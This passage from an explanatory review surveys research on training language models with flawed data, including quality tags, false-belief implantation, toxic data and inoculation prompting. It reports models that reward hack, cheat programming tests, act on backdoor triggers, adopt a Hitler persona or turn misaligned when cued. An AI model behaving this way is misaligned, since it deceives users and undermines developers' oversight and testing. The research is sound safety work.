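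Descriptions without code did much less damage than code with warnings. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that only read an error and were not trained on it. Gumaan gave six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, a record of a tool call that had just failed. The probability of repeating that call, among a fixed set of possible next calls, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The wording of the call accounted for 83% of the damage, and marking it as a failure had only a small effect. Replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the problem.

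### False documents marked as false

Even if larger models understand warnings better, that may not change what they learn. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested disclaimers on Llama 3.3 70B, using false claims instead of code. One claim was that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450 °F, not 350 °F. For each claim, the team generated 40,000 documents that treat it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and fine-tuned the model on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. After this training, the model generally used the claims in practical tasks and estimates, and defended all but the most absurd ones in a debate, which the team calls belief.

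They then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. The short version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both weakened the models' belief in egregiously false claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. A more conspicuous notice, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

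The model could understand the disclaimers. When the team asked it directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. But that question never came up in training, and a disclaimer that a document is false doesn't help much with predicting that the oven temperature in it will be 450.

Telling the model to pretend worked better. The team turned the material into conversations, each beginning with a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's first message) that stated the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. The model did not believe the claims when the team tested it without this prompt. Placing the same instruction above documents eliminated belief in the egregious claims but only reduced belief in the others. The chat format alone does not explain the result, because conversations with a plain notice that the claims were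 false weakened belief only in the egregious ones.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the model learn the claims as part of a role, which leaves its ordinary answers unchanged. A simpler explanation is that the model may have had little need to store the false facts, because the system prompt already contained them and the model could use them there to predict the answers. In the documents, the summary of the false facts was part of the text, so if it counted in the loss, the model had to learn the facts to predict it. Training with a system prompt that tells the model to pretend but leaves out the facts would help to separate these explanations.

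The team's standard recipe also includes something close to a tag. Each false document starts with a fixed marker, which has no weight in the loss, and the ordinary web pages have no marker. Without the marker and the web pages, the model often brought up the implanted claim, such as baking cakes at 450 °F, in conversations about other subjects. With both, it did so much less often, but its belief in the claim stayed about as strong, so it still repeated the claim when asked about baking.

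### Tags on every sentence

The main early experiment on quality tags used small models. For Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the aim was to let a model learn from undesirable text without imitating it later. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, and dealt with one flaw at a time: offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, or violations of a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer gave every sentence or line x a score R(x), and the tag c followed from a threshold t:

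c = good if R(x) ≥ t, otherwise bad

The model learned to predict the text together with its tags, a method known as conditional training. When the team used the model, they started its text with the "good" tag.

A classifier rated the offensiveness of 4,096 samples from each model on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after pretraining with tags. Filtering out the worst documents also worked well, and gave the best results for code style. But for personal information and code style, filtering moved the model's predictions furthest from GPT-3's, a much larger model used as a standard of general ability. Tagged models did about as well as ordinary ones on language tasks. On a programming test, tagged models did worse than ordinary ones, and filtered models matched or beat the tagged ones.

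The team also tried training against the bad sentences. This greatly reduced offensive language but only slightly affected personal information and code style.

A model that has learned to predict quality tags can also write them, so it might produce a "bad" tag halfway through an answer and then continue with text that fits the tag. To prevent this, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) set the probability of both tags to zero during generation for offensive language and personal information, but blocked only the "bad" tag for code. By contrast, Enkhbayar's model could write its own warning, and it did so every time.

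A quality tag is only as accurate as the scorer that assigns it. Suppose half of the training text is tagged "good" and half "bad", and that 1% of the "good" text and 80% of the "bad" text is offensive. A model that reproduces these frequencies writes offensive text 40.5% of the time if it chooses its own tag, and 1% of the time if the user sets the tag to "good". The tag cannot remove this 1%, because it comes from text the scorer mislabeled.

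The tags also worked better when they were used from the start of pretraining. For personal information, where a lower score is better, the average score was 0.0013 when Korbak and colleagues used tags throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when they used them only for the second half, and 0.0023 when they used them only for the last tenth. Even with full tagging, another language model searching for prompts that provoke bad output kept finding more effective ones through all ten rounds.

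### Tags for failed runs and biased feedback

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to agents in 2024. They kept failed runs in the fine-tuning data and added a prefix to each prompt that labeled the run as a success or a failure. When the agent is in use, the prompt includes the success prefix. Unlike masking, this doesn't require anyone to find the individual mistakes, but a single label cannot separate a run's good steps from its bad ones.

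Another option is to change the task so that the failed run becomes a success. *AgentHER* (2026) writes a new goal for each failed run and keeps the run only if two language models judge that it achieves the goal. The observations in the run must also support every factual claim in the new goal. In the shopping example, where the agent selected a green brush instead of a beige one, the new goal could be to buy a green brush. This works when the agent did something useful by mistake, but a run that ends in a crash may not achieve anything worth asking for.

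Sometimes a developer has only faulty examples, but their faults differ and are known. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label could then elicit a quality that no training example had. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers to political questions, each written from a strongly or moderately progressive or conservative point of view, which they named in the prompt. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which they had never used in training.

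Another model compared the answers to pairs of opposing political requests and judged whether they were even-handed.

| Training | Even-handed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0 |
| Biased answers, no labels | 49.8 |
| Biased answers, shuffled labels | 49.4 |
| Biased answers, correct labels | 64.8 |

The control with shuffled labels showed that extra text in the prompt did not help by itself. Correct labels recovered nearly half of what the biased training had removed. The original model was still much more even-handed, though it also refused to answer more often. A developer who can leave out the biased answers would do better to omit them than to label them. Labels are more interesting when the biased data also teaches a skill the developer needs, but this experiment did not test that case.

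In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting it and s for accepting it. The value of s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training, and a label in the prompt indicated it. If the values are evenly spread, accepting a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so without labels the reward doesn't favor rejecting wrong answers. A model trained with labels can learn to reject them when s is below 1.

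In the test, the label set s to zero. The model accepted a wrong answer in 21.6% of problems, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. Harris and colleagues repeated the training nine times, and three of the labelled models failed to learn the difference. The model had not seen a value of zero in training, but it had been rewarded for truthful answers at every value between 0.5 and 1. The political experiment is the harder test because none of its training labels was paired with an even-handed answer.

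### Tagging and rewriting harmful text

Tags have also worked on a model large enough to hold a conversation. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that a classifier had scored for harmfulness. They inserted a marker at random positions throughout each harmful passage, rather than labelling its start, so that markers made up 5% of the passage's length. Safe text never contained the marker.

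One method uses this marker to filter text as the model writes it. At each step, the method considers several possible continuations and calculates how likely the marker is to be the next token after each one. It discards the half for which the marker is most likely and picks the most probable continuation from the rest. The user doesn't have to set a tag, but the extra calculation makes writing slower.

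The team also rewrote harmful text. For example, they turned a web page about souvenir postcards of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child. For the most harmful pages, they generated dialogues in which someone asks for help with something harmful and the assistant declines and explains why. They then rewrote these dialogues as articles that teach moral lessons.

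All the models went through the same kind of safety fine-tuning and afterwards refused nearly all harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned them on the harmless math word problems in GSM8K, a step known to weaken safety training, and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6 |
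| The same, with refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0 |
| The same, with harmfulness tags | about 8 |

Adding the tags improved results considerably beyond rewriting alone. When the team added them only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, which agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding about timing. The tagged model also saw some tagged examples during safety fine-tuning, so pretraining was not the only difference.

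Training on only the safest text made the model slightly less safe than training on all the text. Maini and colleagues argue that a model never trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The safest text was also a narrower selection of the web, which may have affected the model in other ways.

### Harmful text as preparation for safety training

If that argument is right, some harmful text in pretraining might make later safety training more effective, even without labels. In an earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. Models trained on text filtered to remove toxic content (insults, threats and obscenities) wrote less of it, but they were also worse at recognising it and at answering questions on many subjects.

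In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to training data. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive content, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic and tested it on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP). Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

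| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean data | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The model whose training data included 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on clean data before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. DPO worked best when 10% to 15% of the training text was toxic, and somewhat less well at 20%. Supervised fine-tuning had little effect, but the differences between the models after DPO were large on both tests. The two models predicted ordinary web text about equally well.

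Steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Li and colleagues looked for a direction v in that activity that separates toxic from harmless text, and pushed the activity the other way. If the model represents another concept by a direction u, with both directions of length 1, a push of size a against toxicity changes that concept by

−a · (v · u)

The push disturbs the other concept almost as much as it reduces toxicity when the overlap v · u is 0.8, but does little damage when it is 0.2. The team defines a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept, ignoring sign. In a tiny model with more concepts than dimensions, a rare concept was more entangled than the others and became less so as its share of the data grew. In the larger models, simple classifiers also detected toxicity more accurately from internal activity when the training data included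 4chan. This supports the explanation for steering, but the team did not measure entanglement in the larger models, and it is less clear why lower entanglement should help DPO.

The study also tagged each pretraining text with its toxicity and then asked the model for non-toxic text. This lowered the Toxigen score to between 19 and 22, but the RTP score was still 28 to 30, hardly better than with no treatment. RTP's prompts are openings chosen to provoke toxic continuations, so a prompt's content may have influenced the model more than the tag did.

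Adding harmful text to the training data is a poor idea when the danger lies in what the model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The models did as well as before on general tests but knew much less about the filtered subject. They still knew little about it after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards had withstood. However, they could use such information when it was in the prompt.

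O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between conduct and knowledge. A model can insult someone or agree to a harmful request without knowing anything precise, so removing examples does not remove the ability. Technical facts come from a small number of documents, and a model that has never read those documents can't easily work the facts out. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the other results. It also suggests that tags are the wrong way to handle dangerous facts. In the experiments on false claims, a marker limited how often the model brought up what it had learned, but the model could still recall it when asked.

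O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models from *Safety Pretraining* with other attacks. The filtered versions they tried did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts with many examples of harmful answers could still make them comply.

### Why tags can work where warnings fail

In next-token training, warnings and tags both act as text that makes some continuations more likely. But conditional training also labels every good sentence, so the model learns from many examples what to write after "good". In Enkhbayar's experiment, the clean code had no matching label that a user could use to request it.

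Controlling the label is just as important. A system that sets the tag to "good" and blocks "bad" keeps the model in the condition that produces good text. If a warning is inside the answer, the model learns to write the warning and may then write the bad content as well. If the cue is in the prompt, as with the classroom request for insecure code or an inoculation prompt, the model reads it without learning to write it.

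Another difference is that the disclaimers dealt with facts, while most of the successful tags dealt with offensive language, style or willingness to help with harm, which a model can show in one context and not in another. A model that learns a wrong baking temperature from a document with a disclaimer can use it to predict any other text about baking, and most of its training doesn't teach it to use that temperature only in documents with disclaimers.

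The experiments described so far cannot distinguish between these explanations, because none of them changed these features one at a time. A direct test would use the same vulnerable programs throughout and vary three things: whether the label is a meaningful warning or an arbitrary symbol, whether it is in the prompt or in the answer, and whether the secure programs have a matching label. Each model would then write programs with the good label, the bad label and no label, and a model trained with shuffled labels would serve as a control.

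If the warning's meaning matters, "DO NOT USE" should produce safer code than an arbitrary symbol in the same position. If only the arrangement matters, the two should produce equally safe code, and both should work once the secure code has its own label that the user can set. The test would also need more outputs than Enkhbayar's 30 programs from each model. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 83.3% and 76.7% would require about 560 from each.

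## Requesting the bad behaviour during training

A developer can also train the model with an inoculation prompt, which requests the flaw, and leave the prompt out when the model is in use. Unlike quality tags, this method requires only a description of the flaw rather than good examples to contrast with the bad ones.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method on a harmless case in *Inoculation Prompting*. They rewrote the answers to GSM8K word problems in Spanish and in capital letters, keeping the mathematics correct. After training on these answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capital letters in ordinary chat.

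To teach a model the capitals but not the Spanish in its training answers, researchers put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every training question and changed nothing else. After fine-tuning, they removed the prompt and gave the model ordinary chat requests. It almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

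The separation was not perfect, because GPT-4.1 used capitals less often after training with the Spanish prompt than after training without it. Qwen2.5-7B did not have this problem.

The method also worked when the two habits never appeared in the same answer. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a set of answers, half of them in Spanish and the other half in French, and it then answered chat requests in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French.

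### Why a request can contain a trait

The loss on an answer in Spanish capitals has two parts:

−log p(Spanish and capitals) = −log p(Spanish) − log p(capitals | Spanish)

Suppose that before training, the model answers an English question in Spanish with probability 0.01, and when it does answer in Spanish, it writes in capitals with probability 0.01. The inoculation prompt might raise the probability of Spanish to 0.95. These numbers are invented, and each habit is simplified to a single choice.

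| Training prompt | Loss from Spanish | Loss from capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 0.05 | 4.6 |

The prompt already makes Spanish likely, so nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the capitals. Without the prompt, training has to make Spanish much more likely after an ordinary English question, and that change spreads to other questions. Tan and colleagues propose this mechanism, in which a trait that is less surprising in training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

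They tested the idea by giving a prompt a new meaning. First they taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". Then they trained it on answers in Spanish capitals, using one of these sentences as the inoculation prompt. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as directly asking for Spanish did, but it had no such effect before the model learned the association. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals than directly asking for them, and the team could not explain why.

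If this mechanism is right, a prompt that makes the model show a trait more strongly before training should also suppress it better afterwards. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects for many candidate prompts and found correlations of 0.90 for a false pattern in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and cheating on programming tests. A developer can therefore compare prompts on the model before training it and discard the weakest.

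The theory does not easily explain the exceptions. None of the prompts made the base version of Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, probably because it had never learned to follow instructions, yet several of them reduced cheating after training. With Mixtral, a prompt containing a worked example of cheating also produced no cheating before training but suppressed it well afterwards. Perhaps the model learns early in training to associate the prompt with the bad behaviour, and the prompt then makes that behaviour unsurprising. This would still reduce the pressure on the model to change more generally, but it would also mean that training itself creates the association.

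### Results on code, reviews and chat

Wichers and colleagues examined whether a model could still learn something useful from the inoculated examples. In one experiment, they trained the Qwen base model on short Python programs that passed the one test shown in the problem by returning a fixed value. This is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well on a check without doing the task the check is meant to measure. The inoculation prompts asked for code that passed the visible test and failed on other inputs.

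Every program in the training data was a cheat, but with two of the four prompts, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. The team suggests that it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheats. When half the programs were correct, the model improved on its results from before training with all four prompts. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C# code, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

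In the restaurant reviews, every score was right, but the team had picked the reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a high score and the others a low one. Llama 3 8B Instruct learned this shortcut and did badly on new reviews with the opposite pattern. The best inoculation prompt, which described the pattern in training, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Prompts that described a false pattern, such as higher scores for reviews about food or shoe size, did much worse.

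For the toxic replies, the model trained on persuasive but abusive comments from Reddit, an internet forum. Four of five training prompts made its later replies less abusive than the usual alternative did, which is to train without a special prompt and ask for good behaviour at the test. The exception described abuse less directly, by asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, using insecure code, reward hacking and a new set of answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on the odd tastes also made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned, even though the tastes were harmless. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt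 describing subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar-looking prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

The method can also help when an attacker has tampered with the training data. In one experiment, the data combined 6,000 secure programs with 6,000 insecure ones whose requests contained a secret trigger. A model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present. An inoculation prompt prevented this by instructing the model to be malicious when the request contained "an unusual token". The same prompt could go on all 12,000 examples, because it did not have to name the trigger or mark the bad examples. Prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

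These methods require the developer to know roughly what is wrong with the data. Wichers and colleagues also found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to behave badly on request, and their early tests suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Adding inoculation prompts to clean data did not significantly harm performance on the main tasks, but it made one model worse at following other instructions.

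### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

Neither of these papers tested inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported doing so in a realistic version of the company's own training. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), models that learned to reward hack also became more broadly misaligned, and inoculation prompting reduced this broader misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic said it had begun using the method to train Claude.

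In these runs, the inoculation prompt was present both when the model wrote an answer and when it was trained on that answer. The Anthropic team proposed that earlier training had taught the model to associate reward hacking with bad intentions, and that permission to hack broke the association. In another version, the team took finished answers, added a prompt that allowed hacking, and fine-tuned on the result. This did not prevent misalignment, especially on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

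In reinforcement learning, a prompt that asks for bad behaviour can lead the model to try more of it during training, as Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Inoculation Adapters*. A developer may then have to suppress behaviour that the model would otherwise have discovered later or not at all. Fine-tuning on fixed examples does not have this risk.

### Bad behaviour behind a cue

Inoculated models behave well in tests without the inoculation prompt, but they have still trained on thousands of bad answers. The main objection to inoculation is that the models may have learned to behave badly when a cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, where a model shows little or no bad behaviour in ordinary tests but behaves badly again when the prompt resembles the training data.

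They first showed that it can happen without inoculation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On the usual non-coding questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the training data, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misaligned answers still appeared with only 5% insecure code.

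This matters both for bad examples left in the data and for those a developer includes on purpose. A model trained on a small share of bad data may show no harm in standard tests and still misbehave in certain settings. In another of the team's experiments, 20% of the training recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of questions about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip.

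Further training on good answers mostly hid the problem rather than removing it. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful answers, GPT-4o was almost never misaligned in standard tests. The Python prompt raised the rate of misalignment to 0.41%, about ten times higher than in the standard tests but still low.

GPT-4.1 models in the classroom control, which were trained on insecure code that users had requested for a class, behaved well in ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing class materials. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

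Dubiński and colleagues then tested inoculation by training eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. Some harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought misaligned answers back. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code, so the inoculated training was the cause.

An experiment with a hidden persona gave the most extreme result. The training data mixed 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, all in an unusual format, with about 3,000 ordinary answers. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a request for its name used that format. The inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs, often completely, as long as the test had no system prompt.

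When the team restored the inoculation prompt, those nine models gave the name Hitler almost every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, although it is an instruction against doing so. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the models claimed to be Hitler between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a famous person from the twentieth century, worked much better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts restored it.

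Shared wording is therefore a poor guide to which prompts will bring the bad behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* compares prompts by the internal activity they produce in the model. Prompts whose activity resembled that of the inoculation prompt were more likely to bring the behaviour back, and this resemblance was a better predictor than similar wording. A developer could use this comparison to choose which prompts to test, but would still have to think of the prompts to compare.

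### Why Anthropic's results were better

Anthropic's models wrote their own training answers and reasoned in writing before each one. Dubiński and colleagues tested both features in fine-tuning, using confident wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt asked for wrong answers to trivia and honest help with everything else, so it did not permit misbehaviour on other subjects.

With the inoculation prompt present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies to 11.6% of questions on other subjects after training on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% after training on wrong answers from another model, Qwen3-32B. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also eliminated the misalignment caused by prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt or asked for the opposite. This fits the proposed mechanism, because answers that a model wrote in response to a prompt are unsurprising to it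 when it is given that prompt again. But Qwen3-32B got little protection from training on its own answers.

Misalignment also fell when the model that wrote the training answers reasoned first. After training on another model's wrong answers written without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned replies 18.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt. When the other model had reasoned before answering, the rate was 6.3% with the reasoning deleted from the training text and 3.1% with it left in. The reasoning text may have helped because it can include an innocent explanation, such as that the user wants a wrong answer. But the rate fell to 6.3% even without that text, so something else about those answers or their format must also have helped.

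The Anthropic team did not test their models with the inoculation prompt restored, so their 75% to 90% reduction is little evidence about conditional misalignment. The kind of bad behaviour may also matter. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that reward hacking is less closely tied to malice in a model's earlier training than insecure code or a Nazi persona is, which would make it easier to excuse.

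### Whether any fixed prompt would do

A model can tie what it learns to any recurring feature of its training prompts, even one unrelated to the behaviour. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this explains part of the apparent success of inoculation. If every training prompt contains the same sentence and no test prompt does, the model may show less of everything it learned, good or bad.

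To measure this, they repeated seven earlier experiments with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about honey or the planet Venus, as controls. These sentences reduced at least one trait in most of the experiments, sometimes by as much as real inoculation prompts did. Even using different neutral system prompts in training and testing lowered emergent misalignment. But in the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant sentences made both habits carry over better outside mathematics.

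Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Riché and Warncke tried to prevent this by rewording the prompt thousands of ways, so that no single sentence could become the cue. In one experiment, the model was meant to learn to write in French but not in capitals, and rewording restored the French while still suppressing the capitals. In most of the other experiments, the unwanted trait returned too. With insecure code, rewording removed the benefit of inoculation.

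They also describe how a prompt can seem to work because it stops the model from learning anything. In the toy case, a prompt asking for both Spanish and capitals would leave almost no loss, so the model would learn neither habit. The same may happen when a model is trained on cheating programs with a prompt that asks for exactly those programs. A good test therefore needs a wanted trait that the prompt does not mention.

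Riché and Warncke used small models and only one training run for each result, but they conclude that when inoculation works well, it works mainly as intended. Controls by Wichers and colleagues support this, since unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones on the same data. A fair estimate of the benefit would compare an inoculation prompt with an irrelevant prompt of the same form, rather than with no prompt.

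A later experiment tested irrelevant prompts further by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice. On questions unrelated to medicine, 37.4% of the model's answers were misaligned after training with no prompt, 14.3% after training with neutral facts such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all" as prompts, and 3.6% after training with the "malicious, evil" prompt. Before this training, the rate was 3.7%.

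The experimenter then restored each training prompt on a smaller set of questions. With the "malicious, evil" prompt, the inoculated model was misaligned 36.8% of the time and the original model 39.7%, so the prompt alone was enough to produce the bad answers. With the neutral facts, the rate was 22.6% for the model trained on them and 0.2% for the original, so the training had created a new trigger. Four other facts of the same length, which the model had never seen in training, triggered misalignment about as often.

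Real system prompts are full of factual statements, such as the date or a product's name, so a model triggered by such statements could misbehave by accident. An honest request for the bad behaviour was the safer training prompt here, because few users would type it and the original model already complied with it. This result comes from one model and one dataset, though, and Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts can also unexpectedly trigger the bad behaviour after training with an honest request.

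### Closing the gap after training

If the developer knows the cue, more training can remove its effect. Gautam and Shah (2026) did this with consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without some addition to the prompt. They collected an inoculated model's answers to about 200 questions without the inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned the model to give those same answers when the prompt came before the questions.

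The tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. After inoculated training on dangerous advice about extreme sports, the models gave misaligned answers between 28.9% and 40.4% of the time when the inoculation prompt was present. Consistency training brought the rate close to zero. Fine-tuning on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced it only partly.

The effect also extended to prompts not used in training. For the sports data, misalignment fell to 3% or less on every reworded or indirect version of the inoculation prompt. It was at most 4% for bad medical advice and 2% for bad financial advice, except with the generic "malicious, evil" prompt. That prompt may be hard to neutralise because it asks for bad behaviour so directly.

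Consistency training suits inoculation particularly well because the developer wrote the inoculation prompt and so knows what the cue is. A cue the model picked up from a few bad examples in a large dataset is harder to address, because possibly nobody knows it exists.

### Inoculating only the flawed examples

The training data can also show the model what to do when the inoculation prompt is absent. Ordinary inoculation puts the prompt on every example, so the model never practises the wanted behaviour without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) changed this with stratified inoculation, which requires a small set of examples known to be clean. They give these examples various other prompts, including neutral ones, irrelevant facts and instructions not to show the flaw, and repeat the clean examples until they make up a quarter of the training.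 The remaining examples get the inoculation prompt.

In three of the six experiments, the training answers combined something useful with harmful advice. For example, the financial answers used technical terms but recommended reckless investments. Only 5% of the examples were clean. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers to general questions that were misaligned.

| Training | Financial advice | Extreme sports | Medical advice |
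|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| No inoculation | 76.0 | 33.9 | 59.9 |
| Every example inoculated | 28.5 | 11.0 | 29.3 |
| Stratified inoculation | 12.6 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| Clean examples throughout | 17.4 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

Stratified inoculation cut misalignment by more than half in each case compared with ordinary inoculation, to rates no higher than after training on a full set of clean examples. The figures for the financial case are less reliable, because well over half of that model's answers were too incoherent to count.

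Repeating the clean examples accounted for only part of the improvement. When the team repeated them just as often but put the inoculation prompt on every example, the model showed more of the unwanted behaviour and less of the wanted one. Mistakenly including a flawed example among the clean ones did considerable harm, while putting an inoculation prompt on a clean example did very little, so a developer should leave the prompt off only the examples they are sure are clean.

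A developer with some clean examples could also discard the rest. Across the six experiments, training repeatedly on the clean 5% alone produced 91% as much of the wanted behaviour as training on a full clean set, compared with 97% for stratified inoculation. It also left less of the unwanted behaviour under harmless prompts, but on the financial data it made nearly half of the model's answers unusable. The flawed examples therefore helped, mainly by adding variety that kept the model from overfitting to a few hundred answers, but they also caused some leakage.

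Anyone could still get the bad behaviour by using the inoculation prompt. Replacing up to half of the flawed answers under that prompt with clean ones reduced the behaviour roughly in proportion to the share replaced. In another version, the prompt worked well only with a password, which a company could delete from users' requests before passing them to the model.

### Inoculation without a prompt

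A prompt can inoculate only against behaviour that it can bring out, and its wording may later trigger that behaviour. Riché and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing the prompt with an inoculation adapter, a small set of additional parameters of the kind used in LoRA. They first train this adapter on the unwanted behaviour alone, then attach it to the model, freeze it and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already supplies the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Before deployment, they remove the first adapter and keep the second.

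Adapters had the clearest advantage over inoculation prompts when the original model could not or would not produce the behaviour. In one experiment, the answers were in French and encoded with a cipher that the model did not know. The model still learned the cipher with inoculation prompts, but with the adapter it learned some French without reliably learning the cipher. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to write it on request, after a prompt had failed to do so.

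Three other experiments tested for surprising triggers. After inoculation with prompts, misalignment reappeared under system prompts that contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure or shared its keywords. The basic adapter produced no new triggers of this kind. An automated search for harmful conversations found none either, though such a search can easily miss rare ones.

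The basic adapter also suppressed more of the wanted behaviour than prompts did. Two other, more complicated versions preserved more of it but brought back some triggers. Averaged over nine experiments, the adapters offered better trade-offs than the other methods, but the results were too uncertain to say by how much. A frozen adapter with random parameters had almost no effect, so the benefit came from supplying the unwanted behaviour.

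### Starting from a better-behaved model

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tests whether inoculation works differently on models whose pretraining data already encouraged good behaviour. It compares two such models with one trained on unfiltered text, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Without inoculation, the three models gave misaligned answers 6.6% to 7.3% of the time after harmful fine-tuning. A strong inoculation prompt reduced this to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

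The drop was about the same in all three models, so the better pretraining data had no noticeable effect on inoculation. The rates without inoculation were also similar, so the better data alone did little against this kind of fine-tuning. Inoculation prompts reduced misalignment more than meaningless prompts did, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present in the test. If the model had only learned to misbehave when it saw that prompt, including it in the test should have removed the protection, so this is evidence that inoculation does more than tie the bad behaviour to the prompt.

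### Sycophancy and the right answer

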